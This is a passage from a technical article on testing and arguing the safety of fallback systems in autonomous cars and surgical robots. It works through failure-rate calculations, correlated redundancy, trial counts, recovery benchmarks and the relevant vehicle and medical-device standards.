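There are fewer comparable measurements for remote operators. Zhong and colleagues, for example, report how often a person had to help in their simulation, but not how long that person took. An operator first has to receive the call and the video, then work out where the car is and what has happened. In the Cruise collision, connecting alone took up to five seconds. If an operator then needed as long as an average driver, the total would be nearly eight seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s covers more than 150 m. Remote takeover can help a car that has stopped or is moving slowly, but it can't prevent a crash that is a second or two away.

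In surgery, the person who takes over is nearby, but the takeover can still be slow. A surgeon at the console can respond within seconds if the instruments and camera still work. If the robot has failed, the staff have to undock it, which took trained teams about 30 seconds on a mannequin. The robot may therefore have to hold the tissue safely for half a minute or more, possibly without a camera image. During that time, it should show the surgeon the last clear image and its age, the force in each jaw, and the step it had reached. Without this information, the surgeon may open an instrument that is stopping the bleeding.

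## Testing a fallback and arguing that it is safe enough

Before a car or surgical robot with a new fallback goes into use, a reviewer who did not design it has to decide whether it is safe enough. Engineers give that reviewer their reasons and evidence in a document called a *safety case*. They must specify which failures the fallback covers and which state it aims for after each one. They must also show that the monitor detects the failure in time, that a manoeuvre is available from every state the machine may be in, and that the risk after arrival is acceptable.

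Good results in ordinary use do not establish any of these points. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robots that handle objects, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) separate formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical results, and warn against treating task success as evidence of safety. A surgical robot may damage the bowel by pressing too hard and still finish a row of stitches, and a test that counted only finished stitches would count this as a success.

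### Evidence for each step, and the usual gaps

Engineers justify the list of covered failures with a hazard analysis, in which they work out how each component could fail and what would follow. Parts that keep sending wrong data are easier to miss than parts that stop working. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a classification of faults in cameras, lidar and radar, describes software faults that freeze or delay images before the car combines them with other data. It also describes calibration faults, which shift the position of everything a sensor detects while the sensor still appears to work normally.

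The evidence for the target states is a list of the equipment that still works after each failure. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) points out that the equipment a car needs depends on whether it has to keep driving or only stop. Designers generally do not work this out for sensing, computing, networks, power and actuators together. A safety case may therefore rely on a spare steering motor to bring the car to a stop on the shoulder, even though that motor runs on the power supply that has just failed.

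The system must detect a fault and complete its fallback within what the car standard ISO 26262 calls the *fault-tolerant time interval*, the time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if nothing intervenes. Engineers measure how long detection and the fallback take and compare the total with this interval, but some delays can be much longer than the average. The surgical monitor that Huang and colleagues tested had a delay more than three times its average when the needle started in an unfamiliar position.

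A proof or a systematic search of states can show that a manoeuvre is always available, but its assumptions may not hold on a particular road. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose giving the fallback two grades, one for its design and one for what the tests support in a given setting. The grades run from T0, a seamless switch to full backup, to T3, no usable fallback. Suppose a car's design earns T1 because it can reach the shoulder, but it can only stop in its lane, which is T2, on a stretch where the shoulder is blocked. The manufacturer then has to qualify the claim, test further or exclude that stretch from the ODD.

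Evidence that the risk is acceptable after the car stops comes from traffic speeds, waiting times and the staff available to help. This evidence is easy to leave out because a test normally ends at the stop. The reporting duties in the new UN rules also leave it out.

Shinde and colleagues also specify that engineers who claim a success rate should state the operating conditions, the type of fault, the scene, the manoeuvre and the deadline. They should report the success rate with its margin of error, the place where the car stopped, and the times taken to detect the fault, start the fallback and reach the MRC. Without these details, a reviewer cannot tell whether "99% successful" refers to an empty test track or a motorway at rush hour. Shinde and colleagues propose only a framework and do not apply it to test results from a real vehicle.

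### Combining the failure rates

Suppose the nominal controller fails once in 1,000 hours, the monitor misses 5% of those failures, and the fallback fails in 1% of its uses. A failure is unprotected if the monitor misses it, or if the monitor catches it and the fallback then fails. The rate of unprotected failures is

0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0000595 per hour,

or about 6 in 100,000 hours. Missed detections account for 5 of the 6. A perfect fallback would therefore still leave 5 in 100,000 hours, whereas halving the monitor's miss rate would reduce the total to about 3.5. In this example, a team that spends its whole budget on a better stopping manoeuvre is working on the smaller problem.

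The calculation assumes that the fallback works as well after a real failure as it did in tests. If it steers by the same camera as the nominal controller, this is false. Suppose one nominal failure in ten comes from that camera, and the fallback then fails every time. The monitor still misses 5%, and the fallback still fails in 1% of its other uses. The rate becomes

0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01)) ≈ 0.000154 per hour,

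or about 15 in 100,000 hours. The fallback now accounts for two thirds of the unprotected failures, so the team's priorities should be reversed. Separate tests of the fallback with a healthy camera would still give a failure rate of 1%, and nobody would notice the problem.

Such links can be subtle. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic measured them between image-recognition networks in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...?* (2021). If two networks each fail with a small probability p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both fail on the same image is about

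ρp + p².

If each network fails on one image in 1,000 and their failures are uncorrelated, both fail on one image in a million. With a correlation of 0.6, both fail on about six images in 10,000, so the second network removes only 40% of the first one's errors.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of 0.57 to 0.74. Varying the network design or starting weights hardly changed them. Separate training data helped most, but the correlation was still about 0.58 for handwritten letters and 0.65 for small photographs. Training the networks to make different mistakes could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it also made each network less accurate. These were simple networks and tiny images, so the numbers do not carry over to a modern car with cameras and lidar, though the formula still applies. When p is one in 1,000, even a correlation of 0.01 would make joint failures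 about ten times as common as independence predicts.

Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Designers therefore have to base their argument for independence mainly on the machine's separate sensors, power supplies and software. Kröger and Brettin cite the nuclear industry, which found that adding identical units could not make failures of vital safety systems extremely rare. Plants needed units of different designs, such as emergency diesel generators of different makes. Extra units also need switching or voting logic to choose between them. Zheng and colleagues note that this logic can itself fail, and that algorithm researchers tend to overlook this.

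### What 300 trials without a failure prove

If a fallback fails in 1% of its uses, it has about a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 independent trials without a failure. 300 trials without a failure therefore support, at 95% confidence, only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, n trials without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one trial fails, the 1% claim requires about 470 trials instead of 300.

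Small tests give only a rough estimate of a robot's reliability. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) report that a physical robot with their monitor completed 35 of 40 reel-packing runs, with no needless recoveries. The true completion rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 96%, and the robot could still start a needless recovery in up to 7% of runs.

Testing the parts separately takes much less time than testing the whole system. To show that unprotected failures occur less than 6 times in 100,000 hours, a company would have to drive about 50,000 hours without one. Testing the parts would take about 60 failures with no missed alarms, to roughly support the example's 5% missed-alarm rate, and 300 successful fallbacks, to roughly support its 1% fallback failure rate. But the company can multiply these rates only if missed alarms and fallback failures are independent,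 which they may not be if the alarm and the fallback share a camera.

The number of trials needed grows quickly with the number of situations a fallback has to handle. A fallback that works on a dry road may not work on ice, so a manufacturer that wants to show a failure rate of at most 1% for each of ten faults in each of five kinds of weather needs 15,000 trials. Showing that an automated fleet causes no more deaths than human drivers would take more driving than is feasible before deployment. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that drivers in Germany cover at least 250 million km per fatality, so the fleet would have to drive about 750 million km without a death to show that it was no worse.

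### Where the trials come from

If the nominal controller fails once in 1,000 hours, observing 300 natural uses of the fallback would take 300,000 hours of driving. Engineers therefore cause most of the failures themselves. In *fault injection*, they disconnect a sensor, delay its data or corrupt a message, then record what the machine does. They know exactly when the fault began, so they can measure how long the machine takes to detect it. But they can inject only faults they have thought of, and those may be easier to detect than natural ones. Huang and colleagues' monitor, for example, missed a much larger share of natural failures than of deliberate ones. If the 5% miss rate in the example came from injected faults and the real rate were 10%, the total would rise from 6 to 11 in 100,000 hours.

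Simulation allows thousands of trials, including ones that start the machine in states too dangerous to create on a road or in a patient. The reliability of the results depends on how accurately the simulation models tyres, tissue and sensors. The failure predictor for the robotic guidewire, for example, worked much better in simulation than on the physical robot.

Closed-course tests use real brakes, tyres and sensors, with dummies in place of pedestrians. They are slow. A team that manages 20 runs a day needs 15 working days for 300 runs. The best use of a track is to repeat a sample of the simulated cases and check that stopping distances and detection delays match those in the simulation. A surgical team can likewise repeat simulated cases on artificial or animal tissue.

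Only operating data include unexpected faults in the proportions that occur in real use. However, a missed detection that does no harm may leave no record, and each software update makes older data less relevant. The records may also omit details a reviewer needs, such as how long a stopped car blocked the road or what a surgical instrument was holding when it failed.

### Why ordinary success rates overstate recovery

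A learned controller may also serve as its own fallback by correcting its mistakes and continuing the task. Its usual success rate is a poor guide to how well it does this. The benchmark *RoboRecover* tests recovery directly by replaying the recorded actions of a simulated run up to the point where the robot has gone wrong, for example by knocking over an object or losing its grip. Another controller then takes over from the same state and tries to finish the original task.

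On the LIBERO set of simulated household tasks, all six controllers succeeded in at least 85.17% of runs from standard starts, but the best at recovery, π0.5, recovered in only 64.40% of cases. π0.5 had succeeded in 94.17% of standard runs. UnifoLM had the highest success rate from standard starts, at 98.83%, but recovered in only 48.00% of cases, so a buyer who chose by the standard score would have picked a controller that recovered less often than π0.5.

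The 64.40% is not an estimate of how often a robot recovers in practice. To remove trivial and nearly hopeless cases, the developers kept only those that a group of four controllers had solved in 10% to 90% of attempts. They also left out irreversible damage, which is the main concern in surgery. The four controllers used to select the cases were also among the six compared. The drop from the standard score is still strong evidence that the two abilities differ, because the tasks and the definition of success stayed the same.

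Controllers were particularly bad at recovering from their own mistakes. On RoboTwin, a second set of simulated tasks, they recovered in 15% to 20% of cases, while the best alternative controller recovered in 58% to 70%. Part of this gap is a selection effect, because the cases came from runs in which the original controller had failed. The gap still supports using a different controller for the fallback instead of letting the first one try again.

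The developers also tried two ways to help π0.5. Starting it 30 steps before the run went wrong raised its success rate to 74.0%, and letting a separately trained controller act for 30 steps raised it to 71.2%. The second result is more useful for real robots, because only a simulator can put a fallen object back where it was 30 steps earlier. In a smaller test on 50 cases, a person who took over by remote control succeeded in 82%.

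### Screening recovery policies before use

A weak recovery policy can be worse than none. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) propose screening candidate policies by their *catch rate*, the share of near-failures from which they recover the machine. To measure it, they let a simulated two-legged walker move without help and saved 200 states in which it had just crossed the limit for handing over control. Without control from there, the walker fell in 88% to 97% of cases, usually within 20 steps. They then started each candidate from these states and counted how often it returned the walker to its safe region.

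They next trained the walker from scratch, with the recovery policy taking over whenever the walker left that region. Only the recovery policy differed between the groups. The reward in the table measures how well the walker performed its task.

| Recovery policy | Falls during training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37,954 | 848 |
| Catch rate 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| Catch rate 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
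| Catch rate 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

The best recovery policy cut falls by almost three quarters. With the other two, the walker had about three times as many falls as with no recovery policy, and it hardly learned to walk. Although one recovery policy saved 72% of nearly lost situations, it also took over in situations that the walker might have survived by itself. The catch rate predicted these results, unlike the score that each recovery policy had reached in its own training.

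The screen tests only what happens after a handover. A policy that had caught 96% to 99% of the saved states reduced falls by only about a tenth when used with an earlier rule for triggering recovery. In runs with this rule, 61% of falls happened in attempts where the trigger never fired, because the walker could collapse without crossing the limit. A reviewer therefore needs both the catch rate and the monitor's miss rate, as in the combined calculation.

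All this evidence comes from one simulated walker and three recovery policies, so the acceptable catch rate could be anywhere between 72% and 97%, and it may differ for other machines. The method should still work on them. Engineers could save simulated states in which a car is about to leave its lane, or an instrument is about to tear artificial tissue, and count how often the fallback prevents it. Starting from random states would make the test too easy, because the machine would often have stayed safe without the fallback.

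The walker also came to depend on its fallback. When Daneshmand and colleagues switched off the best recovery policy after training, the reward fell from 636 to 260. If a nominal controller was trained with a fallback, engineers should also test it without one, or they may underestimate how often it fails.

### Counting needless fallbacks

A miss rate means little without the rate of needless fallbacks, because a monitor that raises an alarm all the time never misses a failure. If the monitor in the combined example also stops the car needlessly once in 100 hours, ten of every eleven alarms are false. In the earlier motorway example, stopping in the lane for half an hour carried a 0.55% risk of a collision. At that risk, the 1,000 needless stops in 100,000 hours would cause 5.5 collisions, nearly as many as the 6 unprotected failures in the same period.

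Making the monitor more sensitive could therefore increase the total harm. Reducing its miss rate from 5% to 2% would prevent about 3 unprotected failures in 100,000 hours, but if this doubled the number of needless stops, it would add 5.5 collisions. Comparing these effects requires the miss rate, the rate of needless stops and the severity of each kind of crash.

The rate also has to be measured per trip or operation. In *RoboRecover*, a monitor for the RoboTwin tasks wrongly flagged about 13% of normal images, and a single flagged image was enough to trigger an intervention. If the errors were independent, ten normal images in a row would trigger an intervention about 75% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because neighbouring images resemble each other. The recovery tests could not reveal this weakness because they included only runs that had already gone wrong.

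One way to avoid needless stops is to ignore errors that do not matter. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a monitor that triggers only when a perception failure poses a significant risk to the planned path. With this monitor, a car that fails to detect a van parked in a side street can drive on. However, the monitor has to judge the danger posed by something the car has perceived wrongly, so engineers need to measure again how many dangerous failures it misses.

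### What the rules require for vehicles

ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software fault. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation arises, and its *controllability*, the chance that the driver will react in time to prevent the harm. Together, these ratings determine how strict the development process must be. Controllability can't be rated this way without a driver, so for driverless cars Shinde and colleagues suggest rating how reliably the car can hand control to its fallback and how easily other road users can predict its behaviour.

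A further rule prevents manufacturers from counting the same fallback twice. If a manufacturer uses the fallback to argue that a failure is controllable, and so needs a less strict process, it normally cannot also present the fallback as the measure that meets the remaining requirement.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, such as the Cruise car's attempt to pull over after its collision. It is the more important of the two standards for a learned fallback, because a network that misjudges an unfamiliar scene has not malfunctioned.

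The current edition of UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers how to build and evaluate the whole safety argument for a vehicle that drives without human supervision, throughout its life. UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes the standard, gives the example of a sensor covered in mud. The manufacturer should be able to explain how the braking, steering and fallback respond, what timing it assumes, what evidence supports the response, and what risk remains. UL describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", so a manufacturer can meet them all and still have a weak case.

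Two newer documents fill some gaps. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles and how to argue that they are safe. UL Solutions gives the example of a car that may fail to detect a kind of animal missing from its training data. ISO 5083 covers the design and testing of automated driving systems. Mudunuri (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, recommends using it with UL 4600 and monitoring vehicles after release. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which works through the example of a car leaving its ODD, proposes that engineers write the safety argument alongside the design and update it with every change. Doing so is better than writing the argument at the end, when a missing stopping place or a shared power supply is expensive to fix.

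Approval is a separate step. European authorities examine a vehicle type before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and states such as California issue permits that they can restrict or withdraw. A car that correctly performs the stopping manoeuvres specified in ISO 23793-1 and UN Regulation 157 may still fail to detect that it needs one.

### What the rules require for surgical robots

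The central standard for medical devices is ISO 14971, on risk management. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the resulting harm is, and reduces the risk, preferably through a safer design and only as a last resort through warnings. It then judges the remaining risk against criteria set in advance, and keeps collecting information after the device is on sale. If the remaining risk exceeds those criteria and the manufacturer can't practicably reduce it further, it may weigh the risk against the medical benefit. The vehicle rules instead compare the risk mainly with the risk from human drivers.

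IEC 80601-2-77 adds requirements for surgical robots but leaves the choice of safe state to the manufacturer's risk analysis. The manufacturer could count the surgeon twice in that analysis, as Shinde and colleagues warn for cars. It might rate a failure as unlikely to cause harm because a surgeon is watching, and then list the surgeon's takeover as the control for the same risk.

In the United States, surgical robots such as the da Vinci have mostly reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. This works well for a new version of a robot that a surgeon steers throughout, but poorly for a learned fallback, because in the older device the surgeon was the fallback. The FDA has other routes for new kinds of device, including full premarket approval for the riskiest. It can also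 approve in advance a plan for later changes to learned software. Such a plan should require a new catch-rate test after each round of training, since a change that improves average performance may make recovery worse.

Neither set of rules contains a specific test for learned fallbacks. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, as low as one in 100 million hours for the most critical functions, but these do not cover a network's wrong decisions. ISO 21448, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 can all apply to a learned fallback in a car, and ISO 14971 applies to one in a surgical robot. None of them sets a minimum catch rate, a number of nearly lost states to test or a limit on needless fallbacks. A reviewer assessing a fallback with a 72% catch rate has no published threshold to compare that rate with, and also needs to know what would have happened without the fallback.
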